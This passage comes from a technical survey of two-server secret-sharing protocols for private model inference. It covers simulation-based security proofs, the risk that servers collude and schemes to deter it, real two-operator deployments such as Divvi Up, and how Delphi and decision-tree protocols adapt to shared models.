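- **Output.** The client receives $\mathcal{T}(\mathbf{x})$. The provider and the servers receive nothing.

In this imaginary world, the hospital learns nothing about the patient because it gets no output, and the patient learns only the prediction. The real protocol replaces the trusted party with two servers that exchange messages. It is secure if nobody can learn more from those messages than they would in the imaginary world.

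### How a simulation proof works

A party's view consists of its input, its random numbers and the messages it receives while the protocol runs. To prove that a view reveals nothing extra, cryptographers construct a program, called a simulator, that must produce a fake view using only the information the party is entitled to. If no efficient test can tell the fake view from a real one, the party could have generated the messages itself, so it learned nothing extra from receiving them.

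**The provider** is the easy case. It receives no messages, so its view contains only its own tree, which the simulator copies.

**A server** receives shares from the hospital and the patient, then many messages from the other server. The shares are uniformly random, so the simulator can draw random numbers in their place. It can do the same for the messages. In the earlier multiplication of 5 by 3, for example, server 1 sent server 0 the numbers 4 and 8. Server 1 had masked both with its random shares of $a$ and $b$, so every pair of numbers was equally likely from server 0's position. Evaluating a tree takes many such multiplications, plus a sub-protocol that fetches the right input value for each node. Earlier work had supplied a simulator for each building block. Zheng and colleagues chain these simulators together, using the fake output of one step as the input of the next.

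**The client** adds the two shares it receives to get the prediction. Its simulator can use the prediction, because the ideal functionality gives the client that value. The simulator draws a random $r$ as one share and uses the prediction minus $r$ as the other. For a prediction of 5 modulo 16, it might produce 12 and 9, or 3 and 2. Real shares follow the same distribution, so the client learns nothing about the tree from them beyond the prediction.

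The security guarantee for the whole protocol is slightly weaker than the secrecy of a single share. It holds only against opponents with realistic computing power, because the sub-protocol that fetches input values uses oblivious transfer, which relies on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve.

### What stays public

Zheng and colleagues keep everything about the tree secret except its depth, the number of input values and the bit length. To hide the tree's shape, the provider adds dummy nodes until every path has the full length. A full tree of depth 17 has 131,071 decision nodes and 131,072 leaves. The provider uploads a threshold and an index for each decision node and a prediction for each leaf, each as a pair of eight-byte shares. The upload totals 6.3 megabytes, close to the 6 megabytes they measured. At depth 30, the same padding would produce more than a billion nodes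 and an upload of about 50 gigabytes, so hiding the shape this way is practical only for fairly shallow trees.

The servers usually know a neural network's architecture, meaning the order, type and size of its layers, because they have to compute each layer. Chen and Khisti (2024), in *SECO*, object that the design of a large language model is itself a valuable secret. Their system splits a network between a gateway server and several remote servers and hides the remote layers from the user. In the outsourced setting, a client needs to know only the size of the input and output, so a provider can hide the architecture from its clients but not from the two servers.

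The servers also see who sends a query and when. If a hospital's model covers a single disease, even asking for a prediction may be sensitive. In *Production Multi-Party Computation via DAP*, Geoghegan and Jones (2026) treat this as a separate problem for private usage statistics. They pair secret sharing with Oblivious HTTP, which sends encrypted requests through an intermediary to hide their origin.

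Some outsourced tree protocols reveal more than the one by Zheng and colleagues. *Silent Guardians* (Li and Zhang, 2026) compares ten earlier designs. In one of the two-server designs, the servers can see which input value each node tests. In another, one server learns the result of the comparison at every level, and therefore the path through the tree. Speed comparisons between protocols should account for these differences, because hiding less information takes less work.

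### What the promise leaves out

A simulation proof covers the messages but not what a client can infer from the predictions. Suppose the hospital's tree compares blood pressure with 140 and the prediction changes at that point. A client who keeps the other measurements fixed and halves the remaining range with each query can find the threshold among 256 possible values in eight queries. The imaginary trusted party would have answered those queries too, so a protocol can fully satisfy the definition and still reveal the threshold. Zheng and colleagues exclude attacks on the machine-learning model from their scope.

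For usage statistics, Geoghegan and Jones use differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise, to limit what the output reveals. Noise is less suitable for medical predictions, because an error that barely affects a sum over millions of people could make one patient's result wrong. A provider may do better to limit the number of queries per client.

Semi-honest security also does not guarantee correct answers, because it assumes that the servers compute correctly. If server 0 adds 3 to its share of the prediction, the patient gets an answer that is 3 too high and cannot detect the error unless the protocol includes extra checks. The ideal functionality also does not check whether the hospital uploaded the model it advertised.

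Additive sharing is especially weak on availability, because every query needs both servers. If each server works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the service works 99.8% of the time. If one server loses its shares of the model, the other server's shares are useless, and the provider has to upload the model again.

### What collusion costs

Two servers that pool their shares can recover the whole model with one addition per number. For the full tree of depth 17, this takes about 393,000 additions, which a laptop can do in well under a second. If the servers kept the shares of every query, they can recover all the queries the same way, including those from years ago. An honest server can protect past patients by deleting its shares of each query and the triples it used, but it can't delete its shares of the model while the service is running.

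If the two servers colluded, nobody else would notice, because the patient would still get the right prediction and the protocol's messages would look the same. In *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (2024), Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues point out that the owner of a shared secret can't detect collusion without access to the channel the colluders used, let alone prove it to a judge. Gong, Henry and colleagues add in *More is Merrier* (2022) that the parties can collude over anonymous channels without recognising each other.

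The same loss can occur without any agreement between the two companies. An intruder who breaks into both servers gets both sets of shares, and so does an authority that can compel both companies to hand over data.

Li and Zhang built a decision tree system on homomorphic secret sharing, so its servers don't need to communicate with each other. The servers could still open a channel themselves, and Li and Zhang leave resistance to collusion for future work.

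### Is it reasonable to assume that the servers won't collude?

Most papers justify the assumption that the servers don't collude in a sentence or two. Li and colleagues argue that service providers would not want to risk their reputations by colluding. Li and Zhang suggest using two independent cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, and consider collusion between them unlikely. A contract can also impose damages for leaking shares. Zheng and colleagues also place the servers in different regions.

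Distance is the weakest of these safeguards. Zheng and colleagues ran their tests on servers in London and Virginia, but Amazon owned both. That setup is fine for measuring network delay, but a real service that used it would rely on one company not to combine the data held on its two servers.

Collusion damages a company's reputation only if somebody finds out, and the protocol gives outsiders no way to detect it. Concern for reputation is therefore probably a better deterrent to large-scale collusion, which many employees would have to keep quiet about, than to a single secret exchange of files. Splitting the data protects most convincingly against a break-in at one company or a dishonest employee with access to one server.

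Criticism of the non-collusion assumption has become more explicit. Chen and Khisti call it a strong assumption that may not match practical environments. Gong and colleagues call it an "Achilles' heel" for the wide adoption of such systems. In *Retrieve-Compute PIR and Its Applications*, Applebaum and Shechter (2026) raise a more specific objection about private information retrieval, in which a client fetches a database entry without revealing which one. In their example, a data owner, Alice, rents two servers from cloud companies and installs the protocol on both. Her clients must believe that the software contains no hidden function for sharing information and that Alice can't log what happens inside the servers. Applebaum and Shechter find it almost paradoxical to trust one untrusted person to set up two parties that don't collude.

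This objection also applies to outsourced inference, at least for the client. The hospital has no reason to steal its own model, but it rents both servers and supplies their software, so it is in Alice's position with respect to the patient's data. Two honest cloud companies would not be enough to protect the data if the hospital had administrator access to both machines. The objection no longer holds when each server's operator controls its software and answers to somebody other than the hospital.

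Another response is to let outsiders check what the servers run. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a developer set up such systems with secure hardware and an append-only log, a public record that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from. This makes the system publicly auditable but requires some trust in the hardware.

Applebaum and Shechter solve Alice's problem with a second server that only serves files from a public encoding of the database, so an ordinary file-hosting service can act as that server without running special software. Private inference can't use this approach directly, because the model is secret and both servers have to compute on it.

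### Deterring and tracing collusion

A contract is of little use if nobody can prove a breach. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) gives the example of a buyer who offers each server $100 for a processed version of its share, with anything that could identify the seller removed. With ordinary secret sharing, a server that sells its share is safe in court even if the evidence comes to light, because the owner created all the shares and could have produced the same evidence alone.

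The owner and the server therefore generate each share jointly, so that the owner doesn't know it. Someone who later obtains the sold shares and the buyer's software for combining them can identify a seller and convince a judge. An owner who lies can't frame an honest server. The method also extends to outsourced computation, where it has to cover every intermediate value, since a server could sell those instead.

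Tracing doesn't fit two-server inference well. The construction for stored secrets works only when recovering the secret takes shares from at least four servers. For outsourced computation, the proven chance of catching a seller falls as the computation gets larger, and a neural network is a large computation. More fundamentally, tracing is aimed at servers that sell to an outsider. If enough servers to recover the secret exchange shares among themselves, there is no sale to trace, and with two servers that is the main danger. Later schemes are more practical, but *Towards Public Tracing* (Dey, Hajra and colleagues, 2026) describes them as still dealing with corrupt servers that hold too few shares to recover the secret by themselves.

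Other researchers try to make colluders betray each other. Gong and colleagues explain the idea with a game. A host splits a random bit between two players. The first player to announce the bit correctly wins \$2 and the other loses \$4, while a wrong guess costs \$4. If the players pool their shares, both know the bit, and each has an even chance of announcing it first:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot(-4) = -1.$$

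They each lose a dollar on average. Guessing without the other share also loses a dollar on average, so players who care only about money do neither.

Gong and colleagues turn this into a payment scheme for private information retrieval and say it applies to additive secret sharing in general. The first server to report collusion is rewarded, or at least not penalized, and its accomplices pay a penalty. For a service with a known end and two servers, the fee plus half the penalty must exceed the value of the secret. If a stolen model is worth \$1 million and the fee is \$10,000, the penalty must be above \$1.98 million, and somebody has to hold that money as a deposit. A service that continues indefinitely needs many more servers than any one query uses, so that no server holds much of value. In outsourced inference, the same two servers hold the same model for every query, so the value is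 concentrated in them. The scheme therefore looks more suitable for protecting individual queries than the model.

*Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017) proposes a similar contract for two clouds, with a reward for the first to report collusion. In that paper, collusion means both clouds agree to return the same wrong result, which the client can use as evidence. But two servers that collude to read a patient's data still return the right result, so they leave no such evidence.

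Dziembowski and colleagues go further by building the evidence of collusion into the shares. Anyone who reconstructs the secret has to compute an enormous number of hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. One machine can do this quickly, but two machines can't feasibly do it together while hiding their shares from each other. At least one colluder therefore ends up with a proof it can show a judge, such as a blockchain program that confiscates the other's deposit. The construction works when all shareholders are needed to recover the secret, so it covers the two-server case. It gives no protection if a single adversary controls both servers, because neither server would then report the other.

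The obstacle for inference is more basic, because the two servers must compute jointly on the secret for every query without seeing it, and the scheme works by making this infeasible for the shareholders. The scheme is better suited to its intended use, secrets such as sealed bids that become public at an agreed time.

### Two operators in practice

The best evidence that two independent organisations can run such a system comes from collecting usage statistics. In the Prio protocol, a phone or browser splits a measurement into two shares and sends each to a different server. The servers check the shares, add up those from all users and reveal only the total. ISRG, the nonprofit behind the Let's Encrypt certificate service, began building a Prio service in 2020 to measure how well Covid-19 exposure apps worked, and later processed more than 12 billion measurements.

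Its successor, Divvi Up, collects statistics from the Firefox browser. According to Jones and Geoghegan (2026), in *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here*, it has processed over 4.5 billion reports in more than three years, with peaks above 450 million a week. They say the hardest barrier, harder than the cryptography, is finding an independent organisation willing to run the second server. ISRG now offers to run one server as a service, which solves the problem for customers who trust ISRG. The second server is inexpensive to run because each report takes little work. They estimate that it costs about $2,000 a month for 100 million reports a week, or less than half a cent per thousand reports.

 

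For Firefox, ISRG's Divvi Up runs one server, and Mozilla runs the other and also receives the total. Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) explains this arrangement by the need for an independent and trustworthy partner. A user who distrusts Mozilla therefore relies entirely on ISRG. A hospital could likewise run one inference server itself and have an outside organisation run the other. Its model would then be safe as long as its own server kept its shares secret, and patients would depend on the outside operator. But the hospital would have to keep a server running, one of the burdens that outsourcing was meant to remove.

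These deployments show that two-operator services can last for years, but they are only partial evidence that private inference services could too. Their servers compute sums, counts and histograms, and Jones and Geoghegan consider general-purpose computation on shares far too resource-intensive for their volume of data. The operators also have less to gain from colluding, since a single browser measurement is worth much less than a trained model. The underlying standard, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*, by Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, was still a draft in October 2026.

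The inference systems are at an earlier stage. Li and Zhang describe their 2026 implementation as a proof of concept, and Zheng and colleagues tested theirs with synthetic trees on machines they set up themselves. Neither test involved two organisations with separate interests, so neither gives evidence about whether real operators would keep their shares apart.

### What the alternatives assume

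Every alternative to two non-colluding servers also requires some trust.

| Arrangement | Who could break the secrecy by working together | What else must hold | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers with additive shares | Both servers | The servers follow the protocol | Messages between the clouds |
| One server, with the model encrypted under each client's key | The server and any one client | The encryption is unbroken | Heavy computation |
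| Three servers with an honest majority | Any two servers | The servers follow the protocol, in the semi-honest versions | A third operator |
| One server with trusted hardware | The server's operator and anyone who can defeat the chip's protection | The chip's design and its maker are trustworthy | Dependence on the chip's maker |

Collusion can still be a problem with a single server that uses fully homomorphic encryption. In the designs that Li and colleagues criticise, the cloud company could sign up as a client, get a key and read the model. The patient's query is better protected, because only the patient has the key to it. Li and Zhang add that the single-server tree protocols they compare reveal which input value each node tests.

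Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning*, explain that the usual three- and four-server protocols tolerate one corrupted party. Adding a third server therefore doesn't make collusion harder, since any two of the three can recover the secrets, and there are three such pairs instead of one. The benefit is speed, as the newest three-server tree protocols in Li and Zhang's comparison need only four or five rounds, whatever the depth of the tree.

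Larger groups of servers can tolerate more corruption. With eleven servers, the protocol by Zhang and colleagues tolerates four corrupted ones if it packs two secrets into each share, while standard sharing of the same kind tolerates five. Finding eleven independent operators would be difficult, since finding a second one is already the main barrier. Chen and Khisti's system protects the user's input even if most of its servers are corrupted, but it needs heavier cryptography and the user has to help compute the first layers.

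Trusted hardware keeps data in a protected area of the processor that the server's operator is meant to be unable to read. One company can then run the whole service at close to normal speed, provided that the chip withstands attacks by someone with physical access to it. In 2020, Li and colleagues also objected that the protected memory was limited to 128 megabytes, which a single layer of a deep network could exceed. That limit was specific to processors of the time, but trusted hardware always requires trusting the manufacturer.

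## Why do neural-network protocols for a client and a model owner not carry over?

Fast client–server protocols for neural networks rely on a model owner who can read the weights and multiply by them directly. If the owner instead gives the model to two clouds as shares, neither cloud can do this. The problem mostly affects the linear layers, because the other steps of these protocols already work on shares.

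Delphi is a useful example because its linear layer is simple. Mishra, Lehmkuhl and colleagues (2020) reported that it makes predictions 22 times faster than the best earlier system. Part of the gain comes from doing the homomorphic encryption in the preprocessing phase, so the owner works with ordinary numbers once the query arrives.

### Delphi's linear layer

Let $M$ be the weight matrix of one layer and $x$ the layer's input, written as a column of numbers. The layer has to compute $Mx$, with all arithmetic modulo a fixed number. The owner knows $M$ and the client knows $x$. Chen and Khisti, whose own system builds on Delphi, describe the procedure as follows:

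1. Before the query, the client draws a random vector $r$, encrypts it under its own key and sends it to the owner.
2. The owner multiplies the encrypted $r$ by $M$, subtracts a random vector $s$ and returns the result, which is an encryption of $Mr - s$.
3. The client decrypts $Mr - s$ and stores it.
4. When the client has its input, it sends $x - r$.
5. The owner computes $M(x - r) + s$.

The two parties now hold shares of the layer's output, because

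$$(Mr - s) + \big(M(x-r) + s\big) = Mx.$$

For a single weight of 3 and an input of 5, modulo 16, the client might draw $r = 12$ and the owner $s = 7$. The client ends up with $3 \cdot 12 - 7 = 29$, or 13. Online, it sends $5 - 12 = -7$, or 9, and the owner computes $3 \cdot 9 + 7 = 34$, or 2. The shares 13 and 2 add up to 15.

The owner learns nothing about $x$ because it sees only an encrypted $r$ and a masked input. The random $s$ stops the client from working out $M$ from $Mr$.

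Steps 2 and 5 fail when $M$ exists only as shares, because both multiply by $M$. A server with the share $M_1$ could still run them, but the result would be $M_1x$ instead of $Mx$. If the weight 3 has the shares 14 and 5, as in the earlier multiplication example, and the input is 5, the server with the share 5 would compute $5 \cdot 5 = 25$, which is 9 modulo 16, instead of $3 \cdot 5 = 15$.

### The two cross terms

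In the outsourced setting, server 0 holds $M_0$ and $x_0$, and server 1 holds $M_1$ and $x_1$. The layer's output is

$$(M_0+M_1)(x_0+x_1) = M_0x_0 + \underbrace{M_0x_1 + M_1x_0}_{\text{cross terms}} + M_1x_1.$$

As with single numbers, each server can compute one of the four products alone, but the other two, the cross terms, need one factor from each server. If the input 5 has the shares 12 and 9, the four products are 8, 14, 12 and 13 modulo 16, and they add up to 47, which is 15 modulo 16. The cross terms are 14 and 12.

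The problem is easier when one party owns the model. If the owner and the client share $x$ between them, the output is $Mx_0 + Mx_1$, and the owner can compute one of these products alone because it knows $M$. Two servers hold only shares of $M$, so they have two cross terms to compute instead of one.

Delphi's protocol can supply both. For $M_0x_1$, server 0 takes the owner's role, since it can read $M_0$, and server 1 takes the client's role, since it can read $x_1$. For $M_1x_0$, they swap roles. Let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the masks that the servers draw as clients, and $s_0$ and $s_1$ the ones they draw as owners. After adding the products they can compute alone, the servers hold

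$$\text{server 0:}\quad M_0(x_0 + x_1 - r_1) + s_0 + (M_1r_0 - s_1),$$

$$\text{server 1:}\quad M_1(x_1 + x_0 - r_0) + s_1 + (M_0r_1 - s_0).$$

All the masks cancel in the sum, which leaves $(M_0+M_1)(x_0+x_1)$. Neither server sees an unmasked number belonging to the other.

The alternative is a matrix triple, described earlier, in which the servers open the input minus a random matrix $A$ and the weights minus a random matrix $B$. The swapped protocol is similar. Each server can add the masked input it sends to the one it receives, so both learn $x - r$, where $r = r_0 + r_1$. Server $i$ can then compute $M_i(x - r)$ and add its share of $Mr$. This is multiplication with a triple whose second member is the model. The servers already hold the model as shares, so they don't need to open a masked copy of it.

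The triple's product also contains two cross terms, which somebody has to compute. Li and colleagues use additive homomorphic encryption for this. Server 0 encrypts its shares of $a$ and $b$ and sends them to server 1, which multiplies each by its own share of the other number, adds the two products and a random mask, and returns one ciphertext. In the earlier example, $a$ had the shares 2 and 5, and $b$ had the shares 13 and 13. With a mask of 4, server 0 gets back

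$$2 \cdot 13 + 5 \cdot 13 + 4 = 95,$$

or 15 modulo 16. It adds its own product, $2 \cdot 13$, and ends with 9. Server 1 subtracts the mask from $5 \cdot 13$ and ends with 13. These are the shares of $c$ that appeared in the earlier table.

For a layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs, the main costs are as follows:

| | Client and model owner | Two servers, Delphi's protocol twice | Two servers, matrix triple and fixed model |
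|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing for each query | One matrix product on encrypted numbers | Two | Two, or none if a dealer supplies the triple |
| Once per model | Nothing extra | Nothing extra | Each server sends $mn$ masked weights |
| Online traffic | The client sends $n$ numbers | Each server sends $n$ numbers | Each server sends $n$ numbers |
| Online computation | One ordinary matrix product by the owner | One by each server | One by each server |

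For a layer with 1,024 inputs, 1,024 outputs and 32-bit numbers, online traffic rises from about 4 kilobytes to about 8. The servers work in parallel, so the extra matrix product need not add delay.

A practical advantage of the matrix triple is that it contains only random numbers, so a dealer can prepare it without learning anything about the model. The material for the swapped protocol depends on $M_0$ and $M_1$, so the servers have to make it themselves.

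With two servers, the encrypted work probably more than doubles. Homomorphic schemes of this type add a little noise to every ciphertext, and multiplying by a larger known number makes the noise grow faster. If it grows too large, decryption fails. A weight below 1 with 16 fractional bits is at most a 16-bit number, but its share is random and can be as large as the modulus. The modulus has 41 bits in the settings that Chen and Khisti take from Delphi. Two servers may therefore need larger ciphertexts, which are slower to process, than a model owner would.

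### The client's work in every layer

In Delphi, the client also has to help compute the ReLUs. Before the query, the owner sends the client a garbled circuit for each ReLU. During the query, the owner sends the labels for its own share, and the client evaluates the circuit to get the next layer's input minus a new random mask. The client returns this masked value to the owner so that the next linear layer can start. The client therefore has to stay connected until the last layer. Because it draws a mask for every linear layer, it also learns the number of layers and their sizes.

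The circuits take up a lot of space. By Liu and colleagues' formula, given earlier, a garbled 64-bit ReLU takes about 31 kilobytes. One of the image networks that Li and colleagues tested has 65,536 ReLUs in its first ReLU layer, which would take about 2 gigabytes. Chen and Khisti report that Delphi could not run ResNet-32, a standard image network, when the client had only 2 gigabytes of memory.

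Using two servers removes this burden if one of them takes over the client's role. That server evaluates the circuits, while the patient only uploads shares and collects the answer. The two servers now exchange the messages that used to go between the client and the model owner.

### Whose key encrypts the model?

A provider could also try to hide the model from its host by encrypting it. Li and colleagues discuss two systems that do this with fully homomorphic encryption, CryptoDL and E2DM. Both need the model encrypted under each client's own key, because the server can multiply the weights and the input only if they share a key, and the client has to be able to decrypt the answer. A hospital with 1,000 clients would have to encrypt and upload its model 1,000 times, and repeat this after every retraining.

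Li and colleagues compare ten systems and find that only four hide the model's parameters from the server: CryptoDL, E2DM, *SecureML* and their own. They rate the accuracy of CryptoDL and E2DM as low because both replace the activation function with a polynomial. In their plot of such approximations, the polynomials fit ReLU well for inputs between about −4 and 4 but very poorly outside that range.

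The comparison shows how designers set up their systems, not what the underlying techniques could do. EzPC, for example, gets a cross for model privacy even though it compiles programs into general two-party computations, which can take shares of a model as input.

Multikey encryption avoids giving every client a key to the model. The provider encrypts the model under its own key, the client encrypts the input under another, and the server combines the two into a result that takes both keys to decrypt. Sperling and Kulkarni show in *SONNI* that a dishonest server can still expose the model by putting encrypted model parameters where the prediction should be, so that the provider unknowingly helps the client decrypt them. To prevent this, the provider hides test values with known answers in the encrypted input and checks those answers before helping with decryption.

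With additive shares, the hospital uploads the model once for all its clients, and no client holds a key to the model. In the system by Li and colleagues, one server owns a key pair, but the servers use it only to make triples, not to encrypt the model or patients' data.

### Garbled circuits between two servers

A two-server protocol also has to specify who prepares a garbled circuit and who evaluates it. In Delphi, the owner prepares it and the client evaluates it. Li and colleagues give both roles to the servers, using a ReLU circuit that does not depend on who trained the model. The circuit adds the two shares of a number, compares the sum with zero, selects the number or zero, and subtracts a random number $R$ chosen by one of the servers. That server keeps $R$ as its new share, and the other receives the circuit's output.

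However, Delphi's method of preparing the circuits saves less online work when two servers run the protocol. In Delphi, the client's inputs to each circuit are $Mr - s$ and the mask for the next layer. The client knows both before the query, so it can obtain their labels by oblivious transfer during preprocessing. Between two servers, each server's share of the layer's output includes $M_i(x - r)$, which depends on the query, so the evaluating server must obtain the labels for its share online. The servers can do the slow part of these transfers beforehand with random choices, but they still need to exchange a correction online for each bit of the share.

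### Why a direct extension of Delphi leaked in SECO

Chen and Khisti wanted to spread a network over several servers and relieve the client of most of the work. They assume three semi-honest servers, any two of which may collude, so their setting differs from the standard two-server model. They discuss two direct extensions of Delphi and reject both.

One way to adapt Delphi to two servers is to give server A the early layers and server B the later ones. The user runs Delphi with A, and then A runs Delphi with B, acting as the client. During this second run, B holds an intermediate value minus a mask that A knows, so the two servers can recover the value if they collude. They also know the weights of the early layers, so they can use a known attack to reconstruct the user's input.

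This leak can happen only if the two servers collude, and a two-server system assumes they do not. The arrangement also doesn't hide the model from the servers, since each can read the layers it holds.

The second extension is closer to outsourced inference. Server A belongs to the service provider and still holds the early layers, but two outside servers, B and C, hold additive shares of the later weights. To prepare a linear layer, the servers need shares of $Mr$, where $M = M_B + M_C$ and all three servers contribute to the mask $r$. Chen and Khisti find that ordinary homomorphic encryption doesn't protect privacy here, because both the weights and the mask are spread over several servers. In Delphi, the owner never has to encrypt its weights. If B and C encrypted their shares of the weights under one server's key, that server could decrypt any shares it obtained.

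Their solution is an encryption scheme with a joint key. The three servers create a common public key, and each holds one part of the secret key. Servers B and C encrypt their weights and masks and send them to A, which computes on the ciphertexts. All three then help decrypt the result, so that only A learns

$$(M_B + M_C)\,r - s_B - s_C.$$

Online, B computes $M_B(x-r) + s_B$ and C computes $M_C(x-r) + s_C$. Together with A's number, these add up to $Mx$.

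Chen and Khisti also change who evaluates the garbled circuits. In a simple three-server version of Delphi, A evaluates circuits that B has prepared, so all three servers have to take part online. In SECO, C evaluates them instead. Server A has its share before the query and can send the matching labels in advance, so it has nothing to do during the later layers.

They tested SECO on ResNet-32 with machines in Australia or North America. The savings for the user were largest when A held only a few layers:

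| Cost to the user | Largest improvement over Delphi |
|---|---|
| Time spent taking part online | 9.9 times less |
| Time spent waiting for the prediction | 2.6 times less |
| Online traffic | 18.5 times less |
| Preprocessing time | 11 times less |
| Preprocessing traffic | 16.6 times less |

The work moves to the servers, whose total online traffic is higher than Delphi's. With 60 layers on B and C, setting up the joint key and preparing those layers took 290 seconds and 21.6 gigabytes of traffic. The servers need new masks and garbled circuits for each query, because these are safe to use only once. Chen and Khisti write that the servers have to run the setup only once per user, which can be true of the keys but not of the masks and circuits.

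Protecting against two colluding servers also increases communication. On a small digit-recognition network with all the layers on the outside servers, SECO took 4.8 seconds and sent 50.5 megabytes. Falcon, a three-server system that assumes no collusion, took 8.4 seconds but sent only 1.1 megabytes.

Two servers that don't collude don't need a joint key. In the swapped version of Delphi, each server encrypts only its own random mask under its own key, and the other server multiplies the encrypted mask by weights it can read, so the weights are never encrypted. Li and colleagues' triple protocol also uses ordinary homomorphic encryption, and they prove it secure against semi-honest servers. SECO therefore shows that one extension of Delphi leaks, but it doesn't show that Delphi's linear layer is unusable with shared weights.

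### What other protocols can contribute

After a linear layer, a client and a model owner hold random-looking shares of its output, just as two servers would. A ReLU protocol that takes such shares and returns new ones never uses the weights, so it should work between two clouds without any change to its mathematics. This applies to four other well-known systems besides Delphi:

| System | Linear layers | Adapting them to two servers | Non-linear steps | Adapting them to two servers |
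|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gazelle | Homomorphic encryption, with weights the owner knows | Run once for each cross term | Garbled circuits | Assign the two roles to the servers |
| MiniONN | Triples made in batches with homomorphic encryption | Use the batching to make triples between the servers | Garbled circuits for ReLU | Assign the two roles to the servers |
| CrypTFlow2 | Oblivious transfer or homomorphic encryption | Run once for each cross term | A fast comparison protocol | Little or no change |
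| Cheetah | Homomorphic encryption on polynomials | Run once for each cross term | A faster version of the same comparison, plus truncation | Little or no change |

Delphi uses Gazelle's method for multiplying an encrypted vector by a known matrix, as Chen and Khisti explain. The method can therefore serve as a building block for each cross term.

Slides on *Oblivious Neural Network Predictions via MiniONN Transformations* (2017) describe secret sharing as the system's core idea. Li and colleagues have adapted MiniONN's batching method to two servers. They pack 4,096 numbers into one ciphertext, so one encrypted multiplication replaces 4,096. This reduced the time for generating triples from almost 80 seconds to about 20 milliseconds. Of the four systems, MiniONN has the clearest evidence that a major component still works with two servers.

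Dong and colleagues describe the comparison protocol of CrypTFlow2 as a fast solution to the millionaires' problem, in which two people find out who is richer without revealing their wealth. It is useful for ReLU because the sign of a shared number depends on the carry from the lower bits of the two shares, as explained earlier. If $a'$ and $b'$ are those lower bits as numbers, there is a carry exactly when

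$$a' > 2^{\ell-1} - 1 - b'.$$

Server 0 knows the left side and server 1 knows the right side. In the earlier four-bit comparison of 5 with 3, $a'$ was 2 and $b'$ was 4. The right side is $7 - 4 = 3$, so there is no carry. In the comparison of 3 with 5, $a'$ was 6 and $b'$ was again 4, so there is a carry. The servers can compare the two sides without knowing anything about the weights.

Cheetah speeds up this comparison with a newer form of oblivious transfer. Its linear layer multiplies two polynomials so that certain coefficients of the result are the entries of a matrix product. This method was designed for an owner who knows the weights, so two servers would have to use it separately for each cross term.

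Some client–server systems need no new linear layer when adapted to two servers. *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* (Diaa, Fenaux and colleagues, 2023) presents a system for a client and a model owner. It builds on CrypTen, a library that computes linear layers on shares with multiplication triples. The same calculations can run between two servers that receive shares from both the client and the model owner.

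Their main contribution is a faster activation function. CrypTen needs nine rounds for a 64-bit ReLU, so they train networks with a polynomial in its place and compute the polynomial in one round. The method relies on the expansion of a power of two shares. For a square,

$$(x_0 + x_1)^2 = x_0^2 + 2x_0x_1 + x_1^2.$$

To square a shared value, each server squares its own share, and the servers communicate only to compute the middle term. A fourth power has three such terms, which the servers can compute all in one round. The polynomial's coefficients have to be public, or the servers would need another multiplication to apply them. In tests with a 100-millisecond round trip, the system was on average four times faster than CryptGPU, a version of CrypTen for graphics processors. CryptGPU was often slightly more accurate because it can run an ordinary network without retraining.

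XONN is an even simpler case. Its weights can take only two values, so it replaces each multiplication with XNOR, a logical operation that takes almost no work in a garbled circuit. If the provider splits each weight into two bits that add up to it modulo 2, the circuit can recombine them with almost no extra work. Shared weights are therefore hardly an obstacle, but the method works only for networks with two-valued weights.

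### Feasibility or efficiency?

The barrier to reusing protocols designed for a client and a model owner is efficiency, since two servers can also privately compute any function that a client and a model owner can. The servers use a general two-party protocol that adds the shares to reconstruct the model and the input, without revealing either, and then computes the original function. *SecureML* made predictions with a secret-shared model in 2017.

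The general method can require a very large amount of communication. A garbled circuit for multiplying two 32-bit numbers needs roughly a thousand AND gates, and a modern scheme uses 32 bytes per gate. The layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs contains about a million multiplications, so its circuit would take about 34 gigabytes per query. A matrix triple reduces the online traffic to 8 kilobytes. Outsourced inference became practical because designers had more efficient ways to compute the cross terms than putting the whole network into a circuit.

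With those methods, hiding the weights adds only moderate overhead for ordinary networks, because most of the online time goes to steps that carry over. Diaa and colleagues cite measurements in which activation functions take up to 93% of the inference time. In the larger of the two networks that Li and colleagues timed layer by layer, ReLUs took about 54 of the 68 seconds online, so the patient would have waited almost four-fifths as long even if the linear layers had taken no time.

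Li and colleagues also found their two-server system about seven times faster than MiniONN on that network, even though MiniONN doesn't hide the model from its host. A system can therefore keep the model private without being slower than existing client–server designs. The comparison doesn't show how much model privacy slows inference, because the two systems differ in other ways.

Protocols that are fast because the owner knows individual weights are likely to lose the most efficiency. If 95% of a model's weights are zero, the owner can skip 19 of every 20 multiplications, but two servers have to do them all because the shares of a zero look like any other random numbers. The owner could avoid this by revealing which weights are zero, but the servers would then learn part of the model.

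## Why do decision-tree protocols not carry over, and what replaces them?

A neural network layer uses all of its inputs whatever the weights are, but a decision tree node uses only one, and which one is part of the secret model. In most client–server protocols, the model owner selects that input by reading its own tree, which two servers that hold only shares cannot do.

### Choosing the input value for a node

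Zheng and colleagues illustrate the difficulty using a client–server protocol that Tai, Ma, Zhao and Chow published in 2017. The patient encrypts every measurement with an additively homomorphic scheme and sends the ciphertexts to the hospital. For each node, the hospital looks up which measurement the node tests and takes the matching ciphertext. The lookup takes almost no computation, and the patient can't see it because it happens on the hospital's machine.

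Suppose the measurements are weight, height, heart rate and blood pressure, numbered 0 to 3, and the root of the tree tests blood pressure. In the outsourced setting, the provider splits the index 3 into shares, such as 12 and 7 modulo 16. Neither server can tell from its share which measurement to take. If the servers combined their shares to recover the index, they would learn part of the tree. *Let's Stride Blindfolded in a Forest* (Ma, Tai and colleagues) describes an early two-server design that allows this leak and also requires the tree owner to stay online as one of the two clouds.

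The rest of the 2017 protocol also relies on the hospital being able to read the tree. The hospital compares each encrypted measurement with a known threshold, then uses the tree's shape to combine the results along every path. In the two-server setting, the servers hold only shares of the thresholds, and the provider wants to hide the tree's shape from them too.

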